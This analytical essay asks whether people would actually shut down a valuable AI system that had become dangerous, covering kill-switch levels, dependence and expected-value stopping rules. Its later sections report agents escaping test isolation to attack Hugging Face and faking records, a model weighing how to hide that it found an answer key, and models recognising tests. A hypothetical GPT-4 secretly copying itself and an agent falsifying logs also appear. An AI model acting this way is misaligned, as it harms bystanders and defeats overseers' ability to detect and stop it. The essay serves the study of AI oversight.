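# Would humans actually shut down a valuable AI system that had become dangerous?

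## The claim that humans could just switch a dangerous AI off

An AI shutdown occurs when the people who run, supply or govern an AI system deliberately stop it from running. Some researchers fear that a capable AI system could turn out to be misaligned, pursuing aims its developers and users did not intend, and that it could then do great harm. A common reply is that people would switch it off. President Trump has given a version of this reply, saying that we "always have something to stop them" (Scribner, 2026, *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*).

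This section concerns frontier models, which are the most capable AI models at a given time. It especially concerns agents, which are AI systems that use software tools and take many steps on their own to complete a task. A shutdown option is the practical ability of some person or body to stop such a system, though those who have it might not use it.

The strongest argument for the claim is that an AI system depends on people to make its chips, maintain its buildings and supply its electricity. As long as it needs those things, a misaligned system has to constantly keep people from stopping it, at every point where they could act, while they need to stop it only once. Shutting down a system on known machines is easy. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, told Hall, in *What even is an AI kill switch?* (2026), that a local cutoff is probably trivial to build: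 "You literally unplug a cable." He thought that local measures could be enough for the incidents seen so far, but called a global stop almost impossible. Hussein Abbass, a computer scientist cited in RTL Today's *Debate over potential dangers* (2026), likewise considers an emergency shutdown practical for a centralised system wholly under its operator's control, but much harder once AI programs have permission to act on other people's machines.

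The claim runs together three questions: whether a switch exists, whether the AI could defeat it, and whether people would use it.

Whether an off switch exists depends on engineering and administration. Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, told Hall that an AI kill switch is still more aspiration than reality, and suggested chips that stop working unless they receive an authorised message every minute. Whether an AI could defeat the switch depends on its abilities and the goals it learned in training. An AI will often do better at a task if nobody can interrupt it, which creates an incentive to avoid shutdown. Scribner notes that researchers do not yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them.

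A working switch might still go unused. Vermeer thinks the incentives are "just not aligned to use a kill switch", even where building one is trivial, because a shutdown would disrupt operations and put the operator at a competitive disadvantage. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, point out that a capable system might also persuade, deceive or coerce the people who would otherwise order the shutdown. But most of the obstacles to using a switch would arise with any machine that was valuable, widely used and only possibly dangerous, even if it could not manipulate anyone.

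### Where a model runs, and what "off" means

A frontier model is physically a very large file of numbers, called weights, which a company loads onto specialised chips in a data centre. Many copies run at once, answering requests from people using an app and from other companies' software, which connects through a programming interface (an API). Training a model takes an enormous number of chips in one place, but running it takes far fewer. As Colgan and colleagues observe, the sites that could run a given system are therefore more numerous, smaller and less visible than those that could have trained it.

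"Off" can therefore mean several things. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, a briefing from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, distinguish them by intervention level, the place where somebody applies the stop. Each level has at least one owner with technical control of the switch, and that owner may be neither the developer nor the owner of the AI. Colgan and colleagues, writing for a Brown University policy laboratory, arrange similar measures as a ladder, from monitoring at the bottom to disconnection from the electricity grid at the top. Put together, the two schemes look roughly like this:

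| Intervention level | What "off" means | Who controls it | What else stops | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User account | A provider cancels a customer's access or an agent's credentials | Developer or cloud provider | That customer's other uses | The agent holds credentials nobody knows about |
| Model | The developer withdraws the model from service | Developer | Every legitimate use of the model | Copies run on machines the developer does not control |
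| Data centre | The operator shuts down the machines | Data centre operator | Other software on the same machines | The operator is unwilling or unreachable, and a court order takes time |
| Network | Carriers and exchanges cut the connections | Many private firms | All other traffic on those connections | One missed path is enough |
| Power supply | The utility disconnects the site | Utility, grid operator or government | Everything at the site | Backup power keeps the site running |

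Broader stops do more damage to bystanders, and the table's order is only a rough guide to breadth. Feldgoise and colleagues stress that each level allows both narrow and broad action. A network operator can block one address or many, and a data centre operator can disconnect one chip or the entire building. Disconnecting a chip disturbs far fewer people than withdrawing a popular model. Electricity comes last on the Brown ladder because cutting it is the least precise and costliest measure. It is also unreliable, since on-site backup power kept data centres running in two recent events when they lost their grid connection.

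People can also take partial measures, such as patching the system, adding a filter, slowing the service or cutting off its internet access. Someone who has these options is under less pressure to shut the system down altogether.

In 2023, OpenAI served GPT-4 from its own machines and Microsoft served it from its cloud. In Second Thoughts' *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?*, the software entrepreneur Steve Newman imagined an OpenAI engineer finding that GPT-4 was secretly preparing to copy itself across the internet. OpenAI would have to turn off ChatGPT, the GPT-4 API, the API for a faster version and the one for customised versions. With data centres around the world, that could mean turning off dozens of separate systems. Microsoft would have to shut down its own GPT-4 service too. Both companies probably also had experimental copies running internally, which perhaps nobody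 had catalogued.

If OpenAI suspends a customer's account, the customer may still have an account with Microsoft. If OpenAI withdraws the model everywhere it can, Microsoft's copies keep running. Cutting the power to a Microsoft data centre would eventually stop the copies there without either company's agreement, but it would also stop everything else that Microsoft's customers run in the building. Stopping the model without that disruption requires both companies to agree.

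Some licensing arrangements leave the developer with even less control. Colgan and colleagues construct a scenario in which a mid-sized firm licenses a frontier model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it on rented machines. The licence governs what the firm may build and sell, but it gives the developer no operational control over the adapted agent, so the developer cannot switch it off.

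### The steps between a warning and a stop

Even inside a single company, stopping a system takes a sequence of acts by different people.

1. Notice. Somebody has to see that something is wrong. With luck the sign is a warning shot, a limited incident that shows a larger danger before the larger harm occurs. In the Brown scenario the agent supplies its operator with falsified logs, and the firm's own monitoring shows nothing.
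2. Judge. The sign may be real, or it may be a false alarm, a warning about a system that is in fact safe.
3. Decide. Whoever is responsible has a stopping threshold, whether or not they would put a number on it: the probability of serious harm above which stopping is worth its cost to them. Dependence, the state in which stopping causes large losses because no adequate replacement is ready, raises the threshold. A fallback (an older model, another supplier or a manual procedure that can take over) lowers it. The prospect of a unilateral stop, in which one developer or state stops while its rivals continue, may raise it again.
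4. Order. Somebody with the authority has to give the instruction. Decision rights are the rules that say who in an organisation may order a stop and who may approve a restart. In public law they are unsettled: Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, finds it unclear who would pull the trigger under lawmakers' kill-switch proposals, what it would shut off and when that would be justified.
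5. Carry out. The order has to reach the right intervention level. Feldgoise and colleagues list what its author needs to know: where the incident originates, which is the least disruptive mechanism that will halt it, who owns that mechanism and how to contact them, and how to verify that the stop has worked.
6. Keep off. Microsoft withdrew its experimental chatbot Tay in March 2016 after Twitter users had manipulated it into producing offensive messages. A week later the company put it back online by accident during testing.

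A failure at any of these steps leaves the system running or restarts it. If, for illustration, each of the six steps independently succeeded 90 percent of the time, the whole sequence would succeed about 53 percent of the time (0.9⁶). This reverses the asymmetry in the original claim, because people have to get all six steps right to keep the system off.

The calculation underestimates the chance of a successful shutdown by ignoring that people can try again. If the harm unfolds slowly enough, an engineer may catch something everybody missed the day before. But the calculation also overestimates that chance by treating the steps as independent. Weak evidence makes the danger harder to judge, which slows the decision and leaves less time to find every copy.

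### Turing, Wiener and the argument from dependence

Early texts on intelligent machines already discuss switching them off, and raise two of the main reasons for doubting that people would do it in time. In *Can digital computers think?*, a BBC radio talk, Turing (1951) granted that people might keep thinking machines subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", but said that even then humans as a species should feel greatly humbled. He did not discuss how anyone would recognise a strategic moment.

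Nine years later, the mathematician Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, addressed that gap. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) challenged the assumption that people can intervene at any time in a machine they have made. Machines act faster than people, who may not understand how a machine is performing its task until long after it has finished. Their criticism then comes too late to be useful, like a driver's reaction after the car has hit the wall. Wiener argued that even if some human action would change the machine's course, people may lack the information they need to take it. He compared this to locomotor ataxia, in which a patient's muscles and motor nerves may be sound but the patient cannot stand because they cannot sense their body's position. He concluded that "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off."

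Later writers tend to repeat Wiener's point about speed, but one of his examples is slow. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output bankrupts its owner, who learns from a huge stock of unsaleable bottles that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He could have stopped it on any day of those six months. A faster switch would not have helped him, because he failed to notice the problem and judge that he should stop.

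*Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) brought the argument from dependence to a wide audience. Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, quoted a passage from a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. The passage describes a hypothetical future in which machines do everything better than people. People let machines make more of their decisions because the results are better, until the decisions that keep society running are too complex for humans to make. This happens without anyone handing over power or any machine seizing it. By then people depend on the machines so much that "turning them off would amount to suicide". The passage's author was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people. Joy called his actions murderous and criminally insane, but thought the reasoning in the passage had some merit and needed an answer.

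In the passage, the switch works, and the whole difficulty is deciding to use it. The argument doesn't need stopping to be suicidal, because people could refuse to stop if the loss merely looked larger than a danger that is still uncertain. However, it assumes that people keep no fallback as they go along, and they could choose to keep one.

*Takeover Not Required*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligence, updates the argument. It says that if a hospital adopts AI and goes from saving one hundred lives a week to two hundred, removing the AI later would mean a hundred avoidable deaths a week. Each stronger system becomes crucial, so unplugging the best one does more and more harm. The essay accepts that shutting down servers or even power grids is physically possible, but argues that this is no reason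 to expect it to happen. It gives an example from 1931, when the US government briefly considered cutting electric power nationwide for two minutes in tribute to Thomas Edison, who had just died. Critics predicted tens of millions of dollars in lost output and a risk to lives, and President Hoover settled for a voluntary one-minute dimming of lights. This is thin evidence about emergencies, because a tribute is a far weaker motive than survival, but it does show how early a society can come to find even a very short interruption intolerable.

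### Two modern accounts of why a stop might not come

British Foreign Office officials once asked the AI researcher Oly Sourbut whether people could just unplug an AI that became too dangerous. *Can't we just unplug it?*, Sourbut's reply, lists six properties that make any system hard to unplug. Rapidity means the system gains power too fast for anyone to react, as a flash flood does. Imperceptibility means people don't notice its growing power or harmful ends until it is too late, as in a coup that depends on treachery. Robustness means that, like the internet, it has no single point of failure. Dependence means people benefit from its continued operation despite the harm, as they do with large banks. Defence covers whatever the system can do to those who try to disable it, from legal protection and public relations to weapons. Expansionism means it replicates, propagates and grows, as a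 computer virus or an invasive species does, and this often brings the other properties with it.

Any one of these properties, if strong enough, can keep a system from being shut down. Robustness, defence and expansionism mostly affect whether an attempted shutdown would work. Dependence would remain a problem even with a perfect off switch, and so largely would imperceptibility, because people don't switch a system off when they see no reason to. Sourbut expected dependence to become a problem first, and thought that emotional attachment and misplaced concern for the welfare of AI systems might create as much pressure against unplugging as economics. Dependence also makes it unclear who "we" are in the claim that we could unplug a system, since anyone who would lose a livelihood or a comfort has a reason to oppose doing so.

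Newman's essay uses the GPT-4 example to show how hard a shutdown would be to carry out, but its main question is whether anyone would even try. A shutdown would hurt particular people, including shareholders, employees and customers, while the benefit of avoiding an unknown chance of an unknown disaster would be spread over everyone on Earth. A correct shutdown would also prevent the disaster that could have proved it necessary. If NASA had delayed the launch of the space shuttle *Challenger* in January 1986, no explosion would have shown that launching in the cold was dangerous. So people put off acting, and each delay can be reasonable on its own. NASA left its Artemis I rocket on the launch pad as a storm approached in 2022 because moving it indoors would have set back the schedule, and by the time the forecast was beyond argument, it was too late to move it.

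Newman's main example is the OpenAI board, which dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and took him back within days. Newman argues that the board was able to dismiss Altman but then came under pressure to reverse its decision, partly from senior employees who stood to receive millions of dollars from a share sale that depended on him. One reader of the essay concluded the opposite, that a shutdown would hold if there were a real reason for it, because the board had support at first and lost it when no good reason for the dismissal emerged. That objection has force, and dismissing an executive is only loosely analogous to stopping a machine. But a real reason would sustain a shutdown only if the people who saw the danger could demonstrate it to everyone else, and early warnings about an AI system may well be too hard to demonstrate.

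Newman would give an independent body the authority to shut AI systems down, set the criteria in advance, rehearse the procedure and keep advanced AI out of critical systems. Even with these measures, he calls shutdown "an extremely questionable safety plan". But in one of his own examples, Microsoft took the chatbot Tay offline only 16 hours after releasing it. The harm was obvious to anyone who read what Tay wrote, and nobody needed it for their work.

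## When stopping is worth its cost

Tay was an easy case because Microsoft lost almost nothing by stopping it. The decision is much harder when many people rely on a system that may well be safe. Whoever decides has to weigh the nearly certain loss from stopping the system against the uncertain loss from leaving it running. The usual tool is expected value. The decision-maker multiplies each possible loss by its probability, adds up the results for each option, and chooses the option with the smallest total.

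### The stopping rule

Let p be the probability that the system causes a disaster if it keeps running, L the loss from that disaster, C the cost of stopping, and q the probability that stopping prevents the loss. Keeping the system running has an expected loss of pL. Stopping costs C and still leaves an expected loss of p(1 − q)L, because the order may come too late or miss a copy. Stopping is therefore cheaper when C + p(1 − q)L is less than pL, which simplifies to:

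pqL > C

Dividing both sides by qL gives the stopping threshold, C/(qL).

As an example with invented numbers, suppose that withdrawing a frontier model would cost $50 billion, the disaster would cost $10 trillion, and stopping would prevent it 80 percent of the time. Stopping is then worth its cost if p, the probability of disaster, is above 50/(0.8 × 10,000), or 0.625 percent. If p is 2 percent, stopping prevents an expected loss of $160 billion at a cost of $50 billion. If p is 0.1 percent, stopping prevents an expected loss of only $8 billion, so it is rational to keep the system running and accept the risk. Given what people knew, that decision would still have been right even if the disaster then happened.

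The threshold is low because L is much larger than C, and a low threshold means many false alarms. If each system people stopped had exactly a 0.625 percent chance of being dangerous, they would stop an average of 159 safe systems for every dangerous one. Anyone looking back at those stops would probably think the people who ordered them were paranoid, even though the policy roughly broke even.

C includes the operator's lost revenue, customers' losses, and any harm to people who need the system, such as the patients in MIRI's hospital example. If a good fallback cut C to $5 billion, the threshold would fall to 0.0625 percent.

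### Whose losses count

A company cannot lose more than it is worth. Suppose the company in the example is worth $1 trillion and bears the whole cost of stopping. For the company, L is $1 trillion instead of $10 trillion, so its threshold is 6.25 percent. If p is between 0.625 and 6.25 percent, the company does better by running a system that society would want it to stop.

Rivals who would carry on with similar systems reduce q, because a unilateral stop may then prevent very little. If q falls from 0.8 to 0.1, both thresholds rise eightfold:

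| Who decides | Loss they count | Threshold if q = 0.8 | Threshold if q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society | $10 trillion | 0.625% | 5% |
| Company | $1 trillion | 6.25% | 50% |

If q fell below 5 percent, the company's threshold would pass 100 percent. The company would then lose money by stopping even if disaster were certain.

The gap between the private and social thresholds depends on the assumption that the company bears all of C, but in practice its customers would bear some of it. If the company bore a tenth of the cost ($5 billion) and a tenth of the loss, its threshold would be the same as society's. So a company is too slow to stop when its share of the benefits of running the system is larger than its share of the harm, and limited liability by itself is not enough to make it so.

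Economists have modelled this gap. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies a firm that suffers less than society from a bad outcome or gains disproportionately from a good one. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman) finds that firms adopt a risky technology inefficiently when they do not bear all the social damage. Competition can make the problem worse. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a catastrophe that would hurt all competitors equally does not affect when they deploy, because the harm cancels out when each compares leading with following. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that in a large enough market, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) even though achieving it has negative expected value for them.

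Executives may take too much risk with AI even if a disaster could kill them too. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that selfish people who value their own survival should accept bigger gambles than humanity as a whole should. A selfish person loses only their own remaining years in a catastrophe, and advanced AI might extend their life by many years.

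### Waiting for better evidence

The operator can also keep the system running while people investigate. Let d be the probability that, if the system is dangerous, disaster comes before the investigation settles the question. To keep the algebra short, assume that stopping always works (q = 1). Stopping now costs C. Waiting has three possible outcomes:

- The system is dangerous and disaster comes first. This adds pdL to the expected cost.
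- The system is dangerous and the evidence arrives in time, so people stop it then. This adds p(1 − d)C.
- The system is safe, and waiting has cost nothing.

Waiting is better than stopping now when pdL + p(1 − d)C is less than C.

If C and L are the same, p is 5 percent and q is 1, the suspicion is ten times the ordinary threshold of 0.5 percent, above which stopping is better than running the system indefinitely. If d is 10 percent, waiting has an expected cost of about $52 billion, and stopping now is slightly better. If d is 5 percent, the expected cost of waiting falls to about $27 billion, and waiting is clearly better. The break-even point is a d of about 9.5 percent. The company with $1 trillion to lose would do better to wait unless the disaster was certain to come first.

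This calculation assumes that stopping later will cost no more than stopping now, which growing dependence could make false. It also assumes that the wait will settle the question. If it doesn't, people may wait again and again on the same terms, because each wait looks worthwhile when judged as though it will be the last. After ten rounds with d at 5 percent, a dangerous system would have had a 40 percent chance of causing the disaster. The expected loss over those ten rounds is about $200 billion, four times the cost of stopping at the start. Ten uneventful rounds are some evidence of safety, but on these assumptions they lower p only from 5 percent to about 3 percent, still six times the threshold.

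Small risks also add up when nobody is deliberately waiting. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, describes danger as a hazard, the chance per month that a catastrophe happens if it hasn't happened already. A hazard of 1 percent a month adds up to about 11 percent over a year. In one example, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, caps each frontier company's existential risk at this level.

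Whether the system must keep running during the investigation depends on where the evidence comes from. Koh and Sanguanmoo distinguish learning by waiting, in which information arrives with time alone, from learning by doing, in which people learn about a technology by using more of it. If researchers can study the system while it is stopped, a temporary stop is attractive because they get the same evidence without risking disaster in the meantime. With p and d both at 5 percent, a temporary stop that settled the question would be worth up to about $25 billion. If the danger shows up only in real use, researchers may learn very little from a stopped system.

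Koh and Sanguanmoo also show why early caution is valuable. In their model nobody can scale a technology back, so early restraint preserves the option of halting later. A reliable off switch would make restraint less necessary, but only if people were still willing to use it after the system had spread.

### Why partial measures often look best

A patch or a filter may remove much of the danger for a small part of the cost. Return to the original example, with q at 0.8 and p at 2 percent, and add an invented patch that costs $5 billion and prevents the disaster 60 percent of the time. Counting both the cost of acting and the risk that remains, the totals are:

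| Option | Cost of acting | Remaining expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep running | 0 | $200 billion | $200 billion |
| Patch | $5 billion | $80 billion | $85 billion |
| Shut down | $50 billion | $40 billion | $90 billion |

Patching is slightly better than shutting the system down. Shutdown becomes the better choice only when p exceeds 2.25 percent, compared with 0.625 percent without a patch.

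However, this depends on how well the patch works. If it really prevents the disaster only 20 percent of the time, its total is $165 billion, almost twice that of a shutdown. People could easily overestimate a patch, because it usually targets the behaviour that somebody noticed. A filter may block that behaviour but leave its cause in place, which makes the system look safer than it is. The most dangerous systems are also the most likely to find a way round a restriction.

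A partial measure can also address the wrong source of danger. Gan distinguishes state hazard, the danger of having a model in use, from step hazard, the danger of training a stronger one. Pausing development removes the step hazard while the pause lasts, but the models already in use remain just as dangerous unless safety work improves them.

If the danger comes from growth, a limit on speed may be an alternative to stopping. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that when a regulator doesn't know what the firm is learning or exactly what it wants, the best worst-case result comes from capping how far a technology may scale in each period and adjusting the cap as evidence comes in. Gan examines a plan in which a lab first puts all of its computing power into safety research, then develops AI at the original pace while using its spare computing power for more safety work. In Gan's scenario, the probability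 of catastrophe is 8 percent even at the lowest research productivity the plan can tolerate, compared with 75 percent at full speed. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of service, including all of the value from the first two years. The 75 percent figure is the AI Futures Project's judgement, and Gan points out that nobody has measured how much a month of research improves safety.

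### How much risk economic models justify

Several economists have asked how much risk of extinction a society should accept for the benefits of AI. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones starts with a simple model in which AI raises economic growth to 10 percent a year but carries a constant yearly risk of killing everyone. Jones values a year of an average American's life at about $250,000, roughly six times what that person consumes in a year. Running AI for another year is worthwhile as long as six times the yearly risk is less than the growth rate, so the risk must be below about 1.7 percent a year. This condition is the stopping rule in different units, with 10 percent as the cost of stopping for a year and six as the loss.

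If running AI carries a 2 percent risk of extinction each year, society should stop at once. If the risk is 1 percent, society should continue until people are rich enough to value a year of life at ten times their yearly consumption. How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Under log utility, where every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, society should run AI for 40 years, by which time consumption has grown 55-fold and humanity has faced a one-in-three chance of extinction. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, extra consumption loses its value faster, and the best time to stop is after 4.5 years, at a total risk of about 4 percent.

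Jones then considers a risk that people take only once, when they adopt the technology. Without AI, growth is 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. The table gives the highest one-off risk of extinction worth accepting:

| Risk aversion | AI raises growth to 10% | AI also halves the death rate | AI brings infinite consumption at once, with no change in the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
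| 1.01 (close to log utility) | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

When risk aversion is 2 or more, wellbeing has a ceiling, so even infinite consumption would not justify much risk. Longer lives would justify far more, because they directly offset the risk of death. Jones notes that the model treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population, and that many people would disagree. Those people would set a lower cutoff for acceptable risk.

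Growiec and Prettner (2025) ask a similar question in *The Economics of p(doom)* about AI that raises growth to 30 percent a year, and get much lower figures at realistic levels of risk aversion. If future wellbeing is discounted at 3 percent a year, a planner acting for everyone would accept about a 45 percent risk of immediate extinction under log utility, but only 0.28 percent at a risk aversion of 1.5. Much of the difference from Jones comes from how they value life. Jones sets the value to match what Americans pay for safety, whereas Growiec and Prettner assume that life at bare subsistence is worth nothing, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. At a risk aversion of 1.5, a year of life is then worth more than 400 years of consumption, compared with six years in Jones's analysis. That seems implausibly high, so 0.28 percent is probably too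 low.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) argues for accepting much more risk in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. Launching it would then raise their life expectancy if the chance of it killing everyone was below about 97 percent. If it added only 20 years, that limit would be 33 percent. The calculation leaves out future generations and values the thousandth year of a person's life as much as their next year. Haggstrom, in *Full Speed Ahead*, calls the accelerationism in Bostrom's paper abhorrent under present circumstances.

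Bostrom's 97 percent figure comes from comparing immediate launch with never launching, and the case for immediate launch weakens when waiting makes AI safer. In Bostrom's timing model, the best choice is often a delay of a few years or less when the initial risk is high. The best delay is shorter if safety progress is very fast, because the risk soon falls, or very slow, because waiting achieves little. Houlden's extension of Jones's model, *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, also allows for pauses. In August 2025 Houlden corrected an error in the code and found that a pause was the best choice in some cases.

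Stopping can be dangerous too. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) criticises models in which a society that stops progressing is perfectly safe. If a dangerous technology already exists, progress may produce a remedy or make people rich enough to spend more on protection. The loss of such a remedy is part of C in the stopping rule.

These models concern the adoption of advanced AI as a whole, so their cutoffs don't apply to a single system. Withdrawing one frontier model for a month does not give up decades of rapid growth or a cure for ageing, particularly if an older model can do most of its work. Keeping that one model running therefore has a much smaller benefit and justifies less risk.

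### What if nobody can estimate p or L?

One objection is that the rule needs numbers nobody has. Jones describes the yearly risks of 1 and 2 percent as "completely made up", yet using the higher one instead of the lower changes the result from running AI for 40 years to shutting it down immediately. People can also justify the decision they want by choosing a low p to keep a system running or an enormous L to stop it.

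But people have to decide anyway. If they keep the system running, they are acting as though p is below the threshold, even if they have never put a figure on it. They also don't need a precise estimate. In the original example, anyone who thinks p is between 2 and 20 percent should prefer a shutdown to carrying on unchanged. Uncertainty about p doesn't justify treating it as zero, either. Suppose a manager thinks there is a 90 percent chance that p is 0.1 percent and a 10 percent chance that it is 10 percent. The manager thinks the system is probably fine, but the average is about 1.1 percent, well above the threshold of 0.625 percent.

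In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) tested how much the uncertainty matters for safety spending. He ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, including extinction risks from 0 to 2 percent and safety spending that ranged from useless to highly effective. On average, the best level of spending was 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent of GDP in about two-thirds of the simulations and zero in the other third, where the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it. The case for spending something therefore holds under a wide range of assumptions. A shutdown can't be adjusted as finely as a budget, though, and the same range of assumptions might not support it.

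L is easier to bound than p if L counts only people now alive. Jones notes that US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules. At that value, the lives of all Americans are worth about $3.4 quadrillion, and the threshold in the original example falls to about 0.002 percent. Counting every future generation could push the threshold so close to zero that almost any suspicion would justify almost any cost. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, argue that democratic governments cannot base policy on reasoning that demands such extreme sacrifices from the present generation. They add that governments don't need such reasoning, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more to prevent catastrophes.

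The objection still applies when reasonable estimates of p fall on both sides of the threshold. An engineer who puts p at 3 percent and an executive who puts it at 0.3 percent can agree about every other number in the example and still reach opposite decisions.

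## Judging whether the evidence justifies stopping

An engineer and an executive who disagree about the probability of disaster can look for more evidence. How much a warning should change their estimates depends on how often a safe system would produce the same warning. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, gives the size of that change.

### How much an alarm should change the estimate

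Suppose that 1 percent of AI systems of some kind are dangerous, and that a test flags 80 percent of the dangerous ones and 5 percent of the safe ones. Out of 10,000 systems, 100 are dangerous, and the test flags 80 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 safe systems. A flagged system therefore has only about a 14 percent chance of being dangerous (80 out of 575).

The same calculation is quicker in odds. The odds of danger start at 1 to 99. An alarm is 16 times as likely from a dangerous system as from a safe one (80/5), so it multiplies the odds by 16, giving 16 to 99. A second, independent alarm multiplies them by 16 again, giving 256 to 99, a probability of about 72 percent.

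A second alarm adds much less evidence if the same fault can cause both alarms. Suppose a fault in the test environment causes the false alarms, and the second test uses the same environment. Nearly every safe system that failed the first test will then fail the second. If 90 percent of them do, compared with 95 percent of the dangerous ones, the second alarm raises the probability that the system is dangerous only from 13.9 to 14.6 percent.

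A dangerous system won't necessarily cause a disaster. If one in ten would do so when left running, the results can go straight into the earlier example, where society's stopping threshold was 0.625 percent and the company's was 6.25 percent:

| Evidence | Chance the system is dangerous | Chance of disaster | Society should | The company would |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test yet | 1% | 0.1% | Keep running | Keep running |
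| One alarm | 14% | 1.4% | Stop | Keep running |
| Two alarms, same innocent cause | 15% | 1.5% | Stop | Keep running |
| Two independent alarms | 72% | 7.2% | Stop | Stop |

After two alarms, the company's decision depends on whether they share a cause, so its managers have a strong incentive to find one.

People who start from different estimates can also stay far apart after seeing the same evidence, even if neither makes a mistake. One alarm raises an estimate of 0.1 percent to 1.6 percent, and an estimate of 10 percent to 64 percent. Someone who started at 0.1 percent would need three independent alarms to reach 80 percent, and a developer may not get that many.

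### Innocent explanations

Anyone who offers an innocent explanation for an alarm is claiming that a safe system would have set it off too. If half of all safe systems would have done so, one alarm raises the probability of danger only from 1 to 1.6 percent. Some innocent explanations are correct. In *The Hugging Face Incident*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander mentions that OpenAI's GPT-5.1 silently used a calculator to add 1 and 1 while answering about 5 percent of unrelated queries. Apparently training had happened to reward using the calculator, though hidden, unrequested actions like these look sinister in a log.

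The incident in Alexander's title is a much harder case. In July 2026 OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents tasks from ExploitGym, a hacking test in which each agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a string called a flag. About 1,200 agents meant to work in isolation found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Three outside investigators examined about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Their findings bear on four common explanations.

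The testers may have contrived a script that invited bad behaviour. *Is AI really trying to escape human control and blackmail people?* argues that a model asked to play Skynet, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films, will write like Skynet without wanting anything. Researchers can check by removing the suggestive parts of the prompt. If the behaviour disappears, the script probably caused it, and if it also occurs in ordinary use, the script can't be the whole cause. At OpenAI, the agents were taking a hacking test with some safeguards switched off, so some hacking was unsurprising. But their instructions allowed them to exploit only one flaw in one target, and the test did not call for an attack on an outside company.

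**A badly configured environment** was also part of the explanation. The agents communicated through a shared store of software packages that did not keep its users apart. Engineers can test whether such a fault explains everything by fixing it and seeing whether the model looks for another way around. They can also check whether the model knew it was doing something it shouldn't. Alexander describes an earlier case in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos came across a test's answer key on a misconfigured machine. A tool that translates a model's internal activity into text showed Mythos considering how to hide that it had found the key. The misconfiguration doesn't explain why it would want to hide this.

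**The model may be too weak to succeed.** Researchers can test this by giving it better tools and more attempts. Weakness did not stop the agents in the Hugging Face attack, which ran their own code on the company's servers and reached private databases. But they never found a general way to fool the test's automated scorer, and they spent most of that effort evading a check that OpenAI had not installed. Even when a model is too weak, researchers still don't know what it would do with greater abilities. A finding of weakness may justify leaving this model running while making its successor look more dangerous.

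A model may have behaved dangerously only because it was trying to do its task. To test this explanation, investigators can ask whether the instructions ruled out the behaviour, whether the model understood that, and whether it did things that didn't help with its task. The ExploitGym case offers real support for the explanation. Between 30 and 40 percent of the tasks were impossible as set, which pushed agents towards cheating. Of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest hour, an AI classifier labelled 97 as seeking access to the scorer or information about it. The agents rarely reasoned about deceiving people. But the instructions allowed only the intended method, and agents often acknowledged that the attack was out of scope. One wrote that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. Some agents also gave up their own chance of success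 to run risky experiments for the others, perhaps partly because OpenAI had trained them to collaborate in certain situations.

Alexander accepts that the AI was in some sense doing what it was told, but replies that misalignment was always going to work this way. That seems right. The AI's pursuit of its assigned task is good evidence against malice, but a system that attacks a bystander to improve its score is dangerous whatever its motive.

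The incident also shows how hard it is to count alarms. About 95 percent of the attacking agents were copies of one research model, working in the same environment and reading one another's messages, so the 700 attackers count as far fewer than 700 independent alarms. Some of the evidence was also suspect, because about 7 percent of the transcripts contained faked records of commands, mostly small tests of the technique. The investigators had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material, even though other copies of that model had taken part in the attack. They could not rule out that it had misled them.

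Developers cannot use a warning sign that appears in every model to decide which one to stop. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found that every model in a recent hacking study tried to cheat at least some of the time. One person may conclude that all the models are dangerous and another that cheating means very little, depending mostly on what they already believed.

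### Models that recognise tests

A clean test result is reassuring only if a dangerous model would probably have failed the test. In the example above, passing lowers the probability of danger from 1 percent to 0.2 percent. But if a dangerous model recognises the test three times in four and then behaves exactly like a safe one, it fails only 24 percent of the time, and passing lowers the probability of danger only to 0.8 percent.

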